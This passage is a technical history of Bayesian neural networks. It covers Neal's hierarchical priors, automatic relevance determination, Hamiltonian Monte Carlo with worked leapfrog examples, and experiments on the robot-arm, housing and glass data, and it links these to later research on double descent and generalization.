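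Neal suggested connecting the inputs directly to every hidden layer, so that part of each unit's total depends directly on the inputs, however many layers lie below. If these connections supply half the variance of every total in a very deep network of step units, then by the same calculation the correlation between a unit's totals at two very close inputs settles near 0.79 instead of zero. The correlation still goes to zero for inputs whose direct contributions are uncorrelated. Part of the function therefore remains learnable, but another part is still rough and noise-like. Researchers tested input connections of this kind two decades later.

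Neal saw a use for a second hidden layer, and preferred to combine a Gaussian prior for the first layer with a heavy-tailed prior for the weights from the second layer to the output. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit responds to a weighted sum of the inputs, so its value changes in only one direction. With two inputs, a large output weight on such a unit produces a straight step or slope across the whole plane. A second-layer unit applies tanh to a smooth random function of the inputs, so it can pick out a curved or isolated region. The heavy-tailed output weights then give a few of these more complex features a large effect on the output.

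In his talk, Neal showed two functions drawn from a network of this type, with 500 tanh units in the first layer, 300 in the second and output weights from a t distribution with α = 0.6, which has even heavier tails than the Cauchy distribution (α = 1). In a wide network, the largest weight is typically about 3.2 times the second largest for α = 0.6, compared with twice for α = 1. The functions illustrate a belief that someone might hold before seeing data, so they provide no evidence that two layers predict better than one.

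### Letting the data set the scales

All these priors have scales, which people can seldom set with confidence. Neal therefore gave the scales prior distributions of their own. The weights in a group are Gaussian with variance σ², and the precision, 1/σ², has a gamma distribution, which can be made broad enough for σ to range over a few orders of magnitude.

This hierarchical prior lets surprising data widen the error bars. Suppose the output at some input has a standard deviation of either 1 or 5, with equal prior probability. An observation of 0.5 favors the smaller value by about four to one. An observation of 4 favors the larger by more than 400 to one, so predictions elsewhere become much less certain. Predictions average over the remaining uncertainty about the scale.

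The prior also depends on which weights share a hyperparameter. A single scale for all the weights into the hidden units expresses uncertainty about how wiggly the function is overall. A separate scale for each hidden unit's output weights links the network's outputs. If the precision corresponding to that scale has a gamma distribution, averaging over the scale gives each weight a t distribution. Grouping the weights by input leads to automatic relevance determination (ARD), which Neal developed with MacKay.

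### Automatic relevance determination

People who build a predictive model often have many measurements and little idea which ones matter. In a finite data set, even a useless input will correlate slightly with the target by chance. Ordinary training, with or without weight decay, gives that input nonzero weights, which add noise to every new prediction. The problem is worst when there are many inputs and few cases.

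ARD gives each input i its own scale σ_{u,i}, shared by all the weights from that input to the hidden units. Neal writes the prior in three levels:

- u_ij ~ Gaussian(0, σ²_{u,i}) for the weight from input i to hidden unit j
- 1/σ²_{u,i} ~ gamma with mean 1/σ²_{u,*}
- 1/σ²_{u,*} ~ gamma

If the data don't support large weights from input i, the posterior favors a small σ_{u,i}, which holds all of that input's weights near zero. A useful input keeps a large scale, so its weights are hardly shrunk. The top-level hyperparameter σ_{u,*} captures how large the scales tend to be, so evidence about one input's scale can affect the estimates of the others.

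The gain is easy to calculate in a linear model. Suppose there are 20 uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, of which two have a true weight of 1 and 18 have a true weight of 0. With 50 training cases and noise of variance 1, least squares estimates each weight with an error variance of about 0.02. Together, the 20 errors add 0.4 to the expected squared error of a prediction. A single Gaussian prior has to use the same variance for relevant and irrelevant weights. That variance should match the average squared weight, 2/20 or 0.1, which shrinks every estimate by a sixth. The added error falls only to 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from the useless inputs.

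ARD gives each input its own scale, chosen by MacKay's method of maximizing the evidence. An input whose estimated weight is w gets a prior variance of w² − 0.02, or zero if that is negative. This removes each useless input completely about 68% of the time and shrinks the two useful weights by only about 2%. The added error falls to roughly 0.16. Knowing in advance which two inputs mattered would have reduced it to 0.04, so ARD removes a good part of the avoidable error, but not all of it. ARD can also do harm when all the inputs matter about equally, because each separate scale is estimated from less information than a shared one.

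MacKay warned that maximizing the evidence over many hyperparameters at once can give an unrepresentative answer. Neal instead sampled the scales along with the weights, so an input of doubtful relevance could have a large scale in some sampled networks and a small one in others.

### Neal's two tests

Neal tested ARD on two artificial problems in which the irrelevant inputs were known. In the first, a network had to recognize a digit from 0 to 9 on a faulty seven-segment LED display, where each segment independently had a 0.1 probability of showing the wrong state. These errors can make one digit look like another, so even the best possible classifier is wrong about 26% of the time. The network also received 17 irrelevant inputs that were on or off at random.

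The problem suits ARD because the right answer is clear-cut. A network with no hidden layer can represent the best classifier, using weights of about +2.2 or −2.2 (the logarithm of 0.9/0.1, with either sign) from each segment to each digit and zero from every other input. Of this network's 240 weights, 170 come from useless inputs.

The second problem used a simulated robot arm that MacKay had studied earlier. Given the angles x₁ and x₂ of two joints, the network predicts the position of the hand:

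y₁ = 2.0 cos x₁ + 1.3 cos(x₁ + x₂) + noise
y₂ = 2.0 sin x₁ + 1.3 sin(x₁ + x₂) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each coordinate, so even a perfect model of the arm would have an average squared error of 0.005, summed over the two coordinates. Neal supplied six inputs: the two angles, a slightly noisy copy of each, and two inputs of pure noise.

The noisy copies make this a harder test of relevance than the LED display. Each copy is strongly related to the hand's position, so a method that examined inputs one at a time would keep it, even though it adds nothing once the exact angle is available. With a single shared scale, the prior favors using both, because splitting a weight u equally between an angle and its copy halves the weight-decay penalty, from u² to u²/2. Half of the copy's noise then enters the prediction. With separate scales, the prior favors one large group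 of weights and one small group over two medium-sized groups, and the data favor giving the large weights to the exact angle.

Neal concluded that the Bayesian approach effectively determined the relevance of inputs automatically. However, both problems were favorable because they had a sharp division between useful and useless inputs, which real data may lack.

### A competition on real data

ARD had already been applied to real measurements in a contest that the American Society of Heating, Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Engineers ran from December 1992 to April 1993. MacKay's *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes the winning entry. In one part of the contest, entrants received four months of hourly weather and energy records from a building and had to predict its use of electricity, cooling water and heating water over the next 54 days. In the other,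 they used four fixed sensors to predict the reading of a motorized sunlight sensor that tracked the sun.

MacKay did not know how much weather history mattered, so he gave the networks moving averages over several time spans along with the current readings, the time and the holidays. For the building, each network had four to eight hidden units and 28 hyperparameters, and took about a day to train on a workstation. The final predictions were averages over several networks. For heating water, the fitted scales indicated that current humidity was irrelevant but its 72-hour average was relevant. For the sunlight sensor, they indicated that all the past readings were irrelevant. This was correct, though MacKay had not understood the physical setup at the time.

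To measure ARD's contribution, MacKay took the finished networks for the building and trained them further with only three shared scales. Their error on validation data rose by 5% to 30%. The official test scores, which are typical errors as a percentage of the average target, were less clear:

| Target | With ARD | ARD switched off | Runner-up | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 16.9 |
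| Cooling water | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| Heating water | 15.2 | 14.2 | 30.6 | 31.0 |
| Sunlight sensor | 3.20 | not tested | 2.75 | 6.19 |

MacKay won mainly because of his heating water predictions, where the networks did slightly better with ARD switched off. This comparison probably understates ARD's value, because the networks without it started from weights trained with ARD and used inputs that ARD had helped to select. MacKay thought ARD might have helped most by guiding the choice of inputs, particularly the long time delays. The contest is therefore stronger evidence for using ARD to explore many candidate inputs than for the benefit of the shrinkage itself.

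In *Bayesian neural networks for classification*, Penny and Roberts (1999) tested MacKay's version of ARD on four synthetic and four real problems, and found it useful only in networks with many hidden units and on data with many irrelevant inputs. Neal found in further experiments, published in 1998, that ARD often helped but not always.

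## 1992 to 1995: sampling the posterior with simulated physics

Predicting with a finite network under any of these priors requires averaging over the posterior, and there is no exact formula for that average when the network has hidden units. Rejection sampling is the simplest way to draw from the posterior. A program draws a complete set of weights from the prior, computes the likelihood of the data under those weights, and keeps the set with probability proportional to the likelihood. The sets it keeps are independent draws from the exact posterior, because each is drawn and kept at a rate proportional to prior times likelihood.

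Neal used this method early in the thesis to illustrate Bayesian learning from six data points. To get ten networks from the posterior, he had to generate 2.6 million from the prior, or 260,000 for each one kept. Each data point therefore multiplied the number needed by about eight on average, and at that rate thirty points would require about 10²⁷ networks per sample. The factor would probably be smaller for later points, since the earlier ones already narrow down the function, but the factors would still multiply.

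Rejection sampling is wasteful because the program draws each new network from the prior, even after finding a good one. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods instead move from the current network to a new one, so that in the long run the fraction of time spent in each region of weight space matches its posterior probability.

### The Metropolis algorithm and its random walk

The oldest MCMC method is the Metropolis algorithm, which dates from 1953 and first served to simulate idealized molecules. For a network, it repeats three steps:

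1. Add a small random change to the current weights to get a proposal.
2. Divide the posterior density at the proposal by the density at the current weights. Move if the ratio is at least 1, and otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio.
3. If the proposal fails, stay put and count the current weights again.

The posterior's unknown normalizing constant cancels in the ratio, so the program only has to compute the prior times the likelihood. To see why the rule works, suppose network A has three times the posterior density of network B. When at A, the program proposes B with the same probability as it proposes A when at B, but it accepts every proposed move from B to A and only a third of those from A to B. If it is at A three times as often as at B, moves in the two directions are equally frequent and the proportions don't change. This condition is called detailed balance. Successive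 samples resemble each other, and the early ones reflect the starting point, so users discard the beginning of a run and average over the rest.

Sampling this way is slow because each proposal takes a random direction, unrelated to the one before. The variances of independent steps add, so after n steps of typical length s, the typical distance from the start is s√n. After a hundred steps, that is only ten step lengths.

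Neal's *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2011) illustrates how slowly a random walk can explore a distribution, using two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.98. Their distribution is a narrow ridge, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across and 1.41 along. Proposals much longer than 0.14 usually land off the ridge and are rejected. Ten steps of that length in a straight line would cover 1.41, but a random walk needs about a hundred accepted steps to travel that far. Very large proposals, with a standard deviation of 2.0, are accepted 6% of the time and make the random walk about as efficient as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in this example, but only because the distribution is narrow in a single direction. A network's posterior can be narrow in dozens of directions at once, so a large random jump would almost certainly be rejected.

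### Treating the weights as a moving object

Physicists had already found a way to make long moves that still succeed. In *Hybrid Monte Carlo*, Duane, Kennedy and colleagues (1987) combined the Metropolis test with the simulated motion used in molecular dynamics. They developed the method for lattice field theory, which approximates space and time by a grid of points. In *The Hybrid Monte Carlo Algorithm for Quantum Chromodynamics*, Lippert (1997) described it as the favorite scheme for full simulations of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the force that binds them. Neal's work on neural networks was the method's first use in statistics, where most people now call it Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC).

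The method turns probability into energy. Let q stand for the list of all the network's weights, and define the potential energy as

E(q) = −log P(q | D) + a constant.

With Gaussian noise and Gaussian priors, this is

E(q) = Σₙ (yₙ − f(xₙ))² / 2σ² + Σᵢ qᵢ² / 2σᵢ²,

where σᵢ is the prior standard deviation of weight i. This is the squared error plus weight decay, so backpropagation can compute its slope.

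Neal suggests picturing a frictionless puck that slides over a hilly surface. The puck's position is q, and the height of the surface is E(q), so probable weights lie in the valleys. The puck also has a momentum p, with one component per weight, and a kinetic energy of |p|²/2. The total energy is H(q, p) = E(q) + |p|²/2, and the laws of motion are

dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −∇E(q),

where ∇E is the slope of E with respect to each weight. The puck speeds up as it goes downhill, and its momentum carries it some way up the next slope.

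The momentum is an artificial addition, but it does no harm. A joint density proportional to exp(−H) is the product of exp(−E(q)), which is the posterior, and exp(−|p|²/2), which is a standard Gaussian. A program can therefore sample positions and momenta together, then ignore the momenta. One HMC update goes as follows:

1. Draw a new momentum for every weight from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate the motion for L short steps of size ε.
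3. Let ΔH be the change in total energy between the start and the end. Accept the final position with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)), and otherwise keep the old position and count it again.

If the motion were simulated exactly, H would stay constant and every proposal would be accepted, however far it had traveled. The potential energy E can still change a great deal along the way, because it trades off against kinetic energy. But without drawing new momenta, E could never rise above the initial total energy, so the sampler could not reach less probable weights.

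A computer has to approximate the motion, and the usual choice is the leapfrog method. Each step consists of half a step for the momentum, a full step for the position, and another half step for the momentum:

p ← p − (ε/2) ∇E(q)
q ← q + ε p
p ← p − (ε/2) ∇E(q)

This sampling method is close to ordinary training. In his 1993 conference paper, Neal also used a variant that keeps most of the momentum after each step and adds a little random noise to it. Without the noise, the variant is backpropagation with momentum, a standard training method in which the weights slow down and settle at a minimum. The noise keeps them moving around the whole plausible region.

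### One leapfrog step, worked through

The simplest case is a single variable with E = q²/2, which corresponds to a standard Gaussian. The slope of E at q is q. The puck starts at q = 0 with p = 1, so H = 1/2.

The slope at 0 is zero, so the first half step leaves the momentum at 1. The full step moves the position to ε. The slope there is ε, and the last half step reduces the momentum to 1 − ε²/2. The new total energy is

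H = ε²/2 + (1 − ε²/2)²/2 = 1/2 + ε⁴/8,

so the step raises the energy by ε⁴/8. With ε = 0.5, the puck arrives at q = 0.5 with p = 0.875. Exact motion over the same time would take it to 0.479 and 0.878.

| Step size | New position | New momentum | Rise in energy | Acceptance probability | Largest possible rise over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.0078 | 0.99 | 0.033 |
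| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | −0.805 | 1.63 | 0.20 | 4.6 |

The last column shows why long trajectories are practical. The errors of successive steps do not accumulate here, because leapfrog keeps p² + (1 − ε²/4)q² exactly constant, which confines the puck to an ellipse. With a step size of 0.5, a trajectory of ten thousand steps from this start still has at least a 97% chance of acceptance. More complicated energies have no such guarantee, but Neal reports that the error usually stays bounded as long as the motion is stable.

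At ε = 2 the factor 1 − ε²/4 reaches zero and the ellipse no longer closes. With a step size of 2.1, the puck's distance from the origin soon grows by a factor of about 1.9 per step. After ten steps it is about 850 units away, and its energy is so high that the proposal will almost certainly be rejected. For a Gaussian with standard deviation s, the step size limit is 2s, so in a problem with many variables the narrowest direction limits the step size for all of them.

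### Why the samples come from the right distribution

The acceptance test corrects the simulation's errors exactly if the simulated motion is reversible and preserves volume. Reversible means that if the puck reverses its momentum and takes the same number of steps, it returns to where it began. Leapfrog is reversible because its three lines read the same forward and backward.

Volume here means volume in the joint space of positions q and momenta p. Each line of the leapfrog method changes only p or only q, by an amount that depends on the other. This is like pushing a deck of cards sideways, which changes the deck's shape but not its volume.

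Now take a tiny region of volume V around a state A, and suppose that a trajectory followed by a reversal of momentum carries it to a region around B. That region also has volume V, and the same procedure would carry it back to A. The probability of being near A and then moving to B is proportional to

V exp(−H_A) × min(1, exp(H_A − H_B)) = V min(exp(−H_A), exp(−H_B)).

Swapping A and B does not change the right-hand side, so moves from A to B are exactly as frequent as moves from B to A, which is detailed balance again. *An Improved Acceptance Procedure for the Hybrid Monte Carlo Algorithm* (Neal, 1992) gives essentially this proof. Drawing new momenta from their Gaussian distribution also leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the whole update leaves it unchanged.

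The proof fails for Euler's method, the most familiar way to approximate such equations, which updates q and p together from their old values. In the one-variable example, it multiplies areas by 1 + ε² at every step. With ε = 0.3, twenty steps enlarge a region to 5.6 times its original area, and the puck spirals outward instead of following its true circular path. An acceptance test could correct for this only by including the change in volume, which may take too much computation for a general method in many dimensions.

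Detailed balance ensures that a chain with the right distribution keeps it. To converge to that distribution from a different one, the chain must also be able to reach every region, and some trajectory lengths can prevent this. The exact motion in the one-variable example repeats every 2π units of time, so a trajectory of about that length returns the puck close to its starting position whatever its momentum. To avoid this, Neal recommends randomly varying the step size or the number of steps slightly between trajectories.

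### Adapting the method to networks

In the 1993 paper, Neal updated the weights together with the hyperparameters that set their scales. In the thesis, he updated them separately, using HMC for the weights with the hyperparameters fixed, then Gibbs sampling for the hyperparameters with the weights fixed. Gibbs sampling draws a quantity directly from its distribution given the current values of everything else, so every draw is accepted.

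That distribution is simple for the priors Neal used. Suppose a group of k weights shares a precision τ = 1/σ², and τ has a gamma prior with mean m and shape a/2, where a smaller a means a vaguer prior. Given the weights, τ again has a gamma distribution, now with shape (a + k)/2 and

mean = (a + k) / (a/m + Σu²),

where the sum runs over the squared weights in the group. If 16 weights have squares that add up to 4 and the prior is very vague, the mean precision is about 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5. With so few weights, successive draws of the precision scatter by about 35%. The noise level works in the same way, with training errors in place of weights, and 400 errors reduce the scatter to about 7%.

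Alternating between weights and scales in this way can be slow. Small weights lead to a small sampled scale, which then keeps the weights small during the next trajectory, so the two can change together only gradually. According to Neal, high-level hyperparameters are often among the slowest quantities to settle.

The other adaptation concerns the step size. The stability limit depends on how tightly the posterior confines each weight, and this varies enormously within a network. For an output weight vⱼ, the curvature of the energy is

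1/σ_v² + Σₙ hⱼ(xₙ)² / σ².

A tanh unit's output never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so with 200 cases and a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the second term is at most 80,000. The posterior for that weight, with the others held fixed, could then have a standard deviation as small as 0.0035. A weight into a hidden unit that hardly affects the output may vary a few hundred times as much. Neal's heuristic sets each weight's step size in proportion to a rough estimate of the width of its posterior, and the user adjusts one overall factor in trial runs.

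The estimates can depend on the hyperparameters, because those stay fixed throughout a trajectory, but they cannot depend on the current weights. If they did, a reversed trajectory would start with different step sizes and fail to retrace its path, and the proof of correctness would no longer apply.

### The robot arm

Neal's test problem was MacKay's robot arm, this time with only the two joint angles as inputs. He used 200 training cases and a network with 16 hidden units, which gave it 82 weights and biases.

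The first experiments, described in Neal's report of April 1992, used simulated annealing to reach a good region of weight space sooner. Annealing starts with a flattened version of the posterior, in which the weights can move freely, and gradually restores its true shape. The 1993 paper describes runs of 500 trajectories, with 1,000 leapfrog steps per trajectory. Each run took about four hours, and the acceptance test rejected about 10% of the trajectories. Some quantities, especially the scales, needed a hundred or more trajectories to settle, so Neal discarded the first 250.

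Averaging the outputs of the other 250 networks gave a test error of 0.00559, slightly lower than any Neal obtained with conventional training, even though the best conventional results had the advantage of weight-decay rates taken from the Bayesian runs. The sampled networks' outputs also varied more for inputs outside the two regions that contained the training data, which is desirable in a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

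For the thesis, Neal lengthened the trajectories to 8,000 steps, and a run took about 19 hours. The results, as average squared errors summed over the two coordinates, were:

| Predictions | Test error |
|---|---|
| Average over networks sampled by HMC | 0.00557 |
| MacKay's network with the highest evidence | 0.00573 |
| The true function (expected error from noise alone) | 0.00500 |

Sampling removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, the part above the floor of 0.00500. This is weak evidence that sampling predicts better. With the 200 test cases Neal used in 1993, the average squared noise varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.00035, more than twice the gap between the two methods. Much of this variation cancels if both methods are tested on the same cases, but one data set still can't show which method is better in general. The robot arm problem is also smooth and nearly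 noiseless, with plenty of data for a network of this size, so a Gaussian approximation should do well on it. The run did show that one could sample the posterior of a real network in less than a day, without assuming anything about its shape.

In 1993 Neal also checked whether the acceptance test was worth having by running the noisy variant of the dynamics without it. At the same step size, the errors were comparable. With a step size two and a half times as large, the simulation twice became unstable and the energy rose sharply. HMC would have rejected many trajectories at that step size, which wastes time but doesn't distort the answer. Neal thought the uncorrected version might suit special-purpose hardware because it was simpler, and much later work on large networks has returned to it.

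### Metropolis and Langevin sampling compared

In the thesis, Neal compares HMC with two simpler methods, the Metropolis algorithm and the Langevin method, and finds it superior to both. The Langevin method is HMC with trajectories of a single leapfrog step. It uses the slope of the energy, so its proposals tend toward more probable weights, but it draws a new momentum after every step and soon loses its direction. It therefore explores by a random walk, as the Metropolis algorithm does.

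If the puck kept roughly the same direction throughout one of Neal's 8,000-step trajectories, it would travel about 8,000 step lengths, while a random walk of 8,000 steps would cover about 89. A random walk would need 8,000², or 64 million, steps to go as far. The actual advantage is smaller because trajectories bend and double back, and traveling farther than the width of the posterior doesn't help.

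In his 2011 review, Neal measured HMC's gain over Metropolis on a distribution with known properties. It has 100 independent Gaussian variables, with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The narrowest variable limits both methods to small steps, but they must move far to explore the widest. Neal tuned each method close to its best and gave them about the same computing time, with 1,000 HMC trajectories of 150 steps against 150,000 Metropolis updates.

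HMC estimated the means of all but the few narrowest variables with about a tenth of the error of Metropolis. Since the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, Metropolis would have needed roughly a hundred times as long to match it. A network's posterior is less regular than this distribution, and its widest direction is usually a curve, so the factor of a hundred won't carry over exactly.

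### Separate peaks and hidden instability

One of Neal's objections to MacKay's Gaussian approximation was that the posterior has many separate peaks. HMC only partly solves this problem. Peaks of probability are valleys of energy, and the puck has to cross a ridge to get from one valley to another. If it starts at the bottom and the ridge is 20 units higher, in a direction where the motion does not depend on the other weights, it needs a momentum above 6.3 along that direction. A fresh Gaussian draw is that large about once in four billion attempts. Most valleys in a real network also have routes around the ridge, but Neal says that HMC is no less vulnerable to isolated peaks than other methods that make local moves.

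Getting stuck at one peak of the posterior matters only if the other peaks differ by more than the numbering of the hidden units. Neal advises doing several runs from different starting points to detect the problem. He warns that simply pooling runs that are each stuck at one peak is not valid, because the share of runs that end at a peak may not match its probability.

A badly chosen step size can cause a less visible failure. The stability limit may be lower in one part of the posterior than in another, so if trial runs stay where the limit is high, the user may choose a step size that is unstable elsewhere. The chain would then leave the unstable region very rarely, and detailed balance implies that it must enter just as rarely. A run of ordinary length may never visit that region, however probable it is, and the output would not show that it had been missed. Choosing the step size at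 random for each trajectory reduces the danger, since some steps will be small enough to be stable there.

### Partial gradients and windows

Almost all the computing time is spent calculating slopes, because each leapfrog step needs a pass through every training case. When the cases are partly redundant, a fraction of them gives nearly the same slope. Neal therefore tried splitting the training set into portions and using only one for each step, scaling up its contribution to estimate the slope for the whole set. With four portions of 50 cases, four steps take as much computing time as one step with all 200.

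The method still samples from the exact posterior when it computes each slope from only a portion of the data. Each step changes only p or only q, so it preserves volume. A reversed trajectory uses the portions in the opposite order, so the method must be equally likely to choose either order. The acceptance test still uses all the data, and it corrects the error from the partial slopes. That error limits how much computation the shortcut saves, because portions whose slopes differ too much require a smaller step size or cause more rejections.

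The windowed variant, from Neal's paper of July 1992, raises the acceptance rate. The energy error fluctuates along a trajectory, so standard HMC may reject a long and otherwise good trajectory because it happens to end where the error is high. Neal's variant compares groups of states, called windows, at the two ends of the trajectory. Suppose each window holds four states, two with energy 0 and two with energy 3, and the current state has energy 0. Standard HMC always accepts a final state with energy 0 but accepts one with energy 3 only 5% of the time. If the two energies are equally likely, it accepts just over half the time. The two windows have the same total probability, so the windowed method always accepts the far one. It then picks a state within that window with probability proportional to exp(−H), which favors low-energy states.

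The current state must occupy a random place in its own window to preserve detailed balance, so the program usually has to simulate a few steps backward as well as forward. It needs little extra memory, because it can keep one candidate from each window and update it as it generates new states. Neal found a significant improvement on a test system of independent oscillators, although with fixed settings the acceptance rate still fell exponentially as the system grew. Using partial gradients and windows together roughly halved the time network training took to converge.

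## 1995: testing whether large networks overfit small data sets

With a working sampler, Neal could test the claim behind the project, that a Bayesian need not use a smaller network because data are scarce. The claim applies when the prior narrows as the network widens, at the rate needed to converge to a limit, and when predictions average over the posterior. Neal did not claim that a larger network always predicts better.

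The claim follows from the convergence of the prior over functions, and it holds for any number of cases. More data may still require a wider network before the predictions stop changing as width increases, because accurate targets are consistent with only a small part of the prior, where slight differences between two priors can affect the predictions.

The widest network is not always the best. If the true relationship had come from the prior for an eight-unit network, averaging over eight-unit networks would give the lowest expected error, and a wider network would do slightly worse. Someone with good reason to believe this should use eight units. Neal objected to choosing eight merely because there are only fifty cases.

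### The robot arm with less data

Neal returned to the robot arm problem, this time with training sets of 50 and 100 cases and networks with 6 to 32 hidden units. With two joint angles as inputs and two coordinates as outputs, a network with H hidden units has 5H + 2 weights and biases, so the smallest had 32 parameters and the largest had 162. Fifty cases contain only 100 target values, so the largest network had more parameters than target values.

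The Bayesian networks' test error leveled off from 8 units up, as the theory predicts. Maximum likelihood overfitted badly with 16 units and was already in trouble with 8. These are the errors for one of the training sets, which Neal called A, next to the 0.00500 that noise alone would cause on average:

| Network | Test error | Excess over noise |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, 6 units | 0.00905 | 0.00405 |
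| Maximum likelihood, 8 units | 0.01155 | 0.00655 |
| Worst Bayesian network | 0.00828 | 0.00328 |

Adding two units (ten weights) raised the excess error of maximum likelihood by about 60%. Even the worst Bayesian network did better than the six-unit network trained by maximum likelihood.

Maximum likelihood is a weak baseline, though, because most people training a network on fifty cases in 1994 would have used weight decay or stopped training early. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of the prior from the benefit of averaging over the posterior, a distinction that became important later.

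Even after the error had leveled off, larger networks gave wider predictive distributions for inputs away from the training data. A small network has to use most of its units to fit the data, which leaves it little freedom elsewhere. A large one has many units that the data hardly constrain, and these can vary in regions without training cases. If a small network's error bars are narrow only because of its size, they understate the epistemic uncertainty. That can be a reason to prefer the larger network even when both predict equally well on average.

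### Houses and glass

Neal also ran tests on two small sets of real data. The Boston housing data give the median house price in 506 census tracts, along with 13 measurements such as the crime rate and the average number of rooms. He used ten-way cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other nine. The average squared error was 6.5, compared with 11.5 for a conventional network tuned by cross-validation. Since prices are in thousands of dollars, the typical errors were about $2,550 and $3,390. The computation took 270 hours.

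That is a large improvement, but Neal cautioned that he had not isolated the cause. It could have come from averaging, the prior, or other choices in the model, so it is only indirect evidence about network size. He also found that vague priors hurt performance, so the prior can't be chosen as freely as the size of the network. A very vague prior leaves substantial probability on functions that vary wildly, and a small data set cannot rule them all out.

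The forensic glass task is to identify a fragment's type of glass from its refractive index and chemical composition. The data set has 89 training cases and 96 test cases. Neal's best network misclassified 24 of the test cases, or 25%. With so few test cases, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish between methods that differ by only a few points. Choosing the best of several networks by their results on the same test cases also makes its error rate look slightly too low.

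Neal made two runs on the glass data with identical settings, and one of them had not converged. Someone who had made only that run could have mistaken its output for the posterior.

### Large networks without averaging

In 1993 Neal blamed overfitting on the search for a single best weight vector. But practitioners have since trained very large networks this way, often with far more weights than training cases, and these networks have predicted new cases well.

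Zhang and colleagues showed how puzzling this is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced all the training labels with random ones, so the labels no longer had any relation to the images. Standard networks still fitted the training labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings. Their error on test images was about 90%, the same as for random guessing. With only some of the labels randomized, the test error approached 90% as the randomized fraction approached one.

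An inability to represent complex functions therefore cannot explain why the networks generalize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that networks limited to simple functions would have failed to fit the random labels. Explicit penalties such as weight decay cannot be the whole explanation either, because Zhang and colleagues found them neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization.

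Belkin and colleagues then proposed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) that test error follows a pattern they named "double descent" as a model grows. The error first falls and then rises, as in the U-shaped curve in statistics textbooks. It peaks near the size at which the model can just fit all the training data, then falls again as the model grows further.

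A linear model from *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) helps to explain the second fall. Suppose there are 50 training cases, and each input feature equals the target y plus independent noise of variance 1. With 50 features, exactly one setting of the weights fits the data perfectly, and it usually contains large positive and negative weights that cancel on the training cases but not on new ones. With 5,000 features, infinitely many settings fit perfectly, and the standard solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Keeping this sum small spreads the weight across many features, which also averages out their noise. For example, if d features each had a weight of 1/d, the prediction error would have a variance of only 1/d.

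Neal's robot-arm results fall on the left side of this curve. By a rough count, a network can fit the training data exactly once it has as many weights as target values, which means about 20 hidden units for 50 cases and 40 for 100. The networks trained by maximum likelihood had 6, 8 and 16 units, so they were approaching the peak, where extra units do the most harm. The bad results at 16 units therefore don't conflict with the good results later researchers got from much wider networks.

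Double descent is older than the thesis. Wilson traces it to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) also cites a paper by Vallet and colleagues from that year.

### Wide support and a preference for simple functions

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that none of this should surprise a Bayesian. They distinguish a model's support, which is the range of data sets to which its prior gives any probability, from its inductive biases, which are how it divides that probability among them. A good model has wide enough support to include even random labels, but gives most of its probability to the kinds of structure found in real problems. The number of weights is a poor measure of either property. Like Neal, they want wide support because beliefs about how data arise typically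 "ought to be independent of how many data points we happen to observe".

If this account is right, other flexible models should behave the same way. Wilson and Izmailov therefore repeated the random-label experiment with a Gaussian process. It fitted all of the random training labels and classified 10.4% of the test images correctly, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, it classified 54.3% correctly. They also estimated the evidence, MacKay's measure of how probable the data are under a model's prior. The evidence fell as they corrupted more labels, both for a Gaussian process on two of the classes and for a Bayesian neural network, so random labels are possible but improbable under both priors.

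The Gaussian process did not exactly match Zhang and colleagues' networks, because it fitted only 72.8% of the true training labels while the networks fitted nearly all of them. The Gaussian process in Wilson's 2025 paper comes closer. It makes no training errors at any level of corruption, and its test performance declines steadily as corruption increases.

Wilson calls a preference that rules nothing out a "soft inductive bias", and illustrates it with polynomials. Take a polynomial of high order, Σⱼ wⱼxʲ, and add to its training error the penalty

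Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1.

If γ = 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalized 1,024 times as heavily as a constant term of the same size, so the fit uses high powers only when the data can't be fitted well without them. Wilson compared a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty to an unpenalized one and to a quadratic, on three problems of differing complexity. The penalized polynomial did as well as the others or better at every size of training set, so there was no need to choose the order to suit the number of cases.

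In Bayesian terms, this penalty is a Gaussian prior that narrows as the order rises, just as Neal's prior on the output weights narrows as the network widens. Without this narrowing, a large model can seem worse than it would under a better prior. In an example from Bishop's widely used 2006 textbook, the evidence favors a polynomial of intermediate order, which seems to support matching a model's size to the data. Wilson attributes this result to a bad prior that gives every coefficient the same variance, so a high-order polynomial drawn from it is unlikely to resemble the data. Rasmussen and Ghahramani had shown in 2000 that the evidence can favor high-order models if the prior narrows as the order rises. The same objection might apply to using the evidence to choose the number of hidden units, as MacKay did.

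Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, likewise conclude that the second descent has a natural Bayesian interpretation. They see no conflict between the second descent and the tendency of Bayesian models to prefer simpler explanations when possible.

Zhang and colleagues had complained that no precise formal measure made such enormous models simple. Wilson's answer is a standard bound from learning theory. Give each possible function h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

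true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of training cases. The number of weights does not appear. What matters is P(h), and a useful choice gives more probability to functions that a short computer file can describe. The cost ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.69 per bit of the compressed file.

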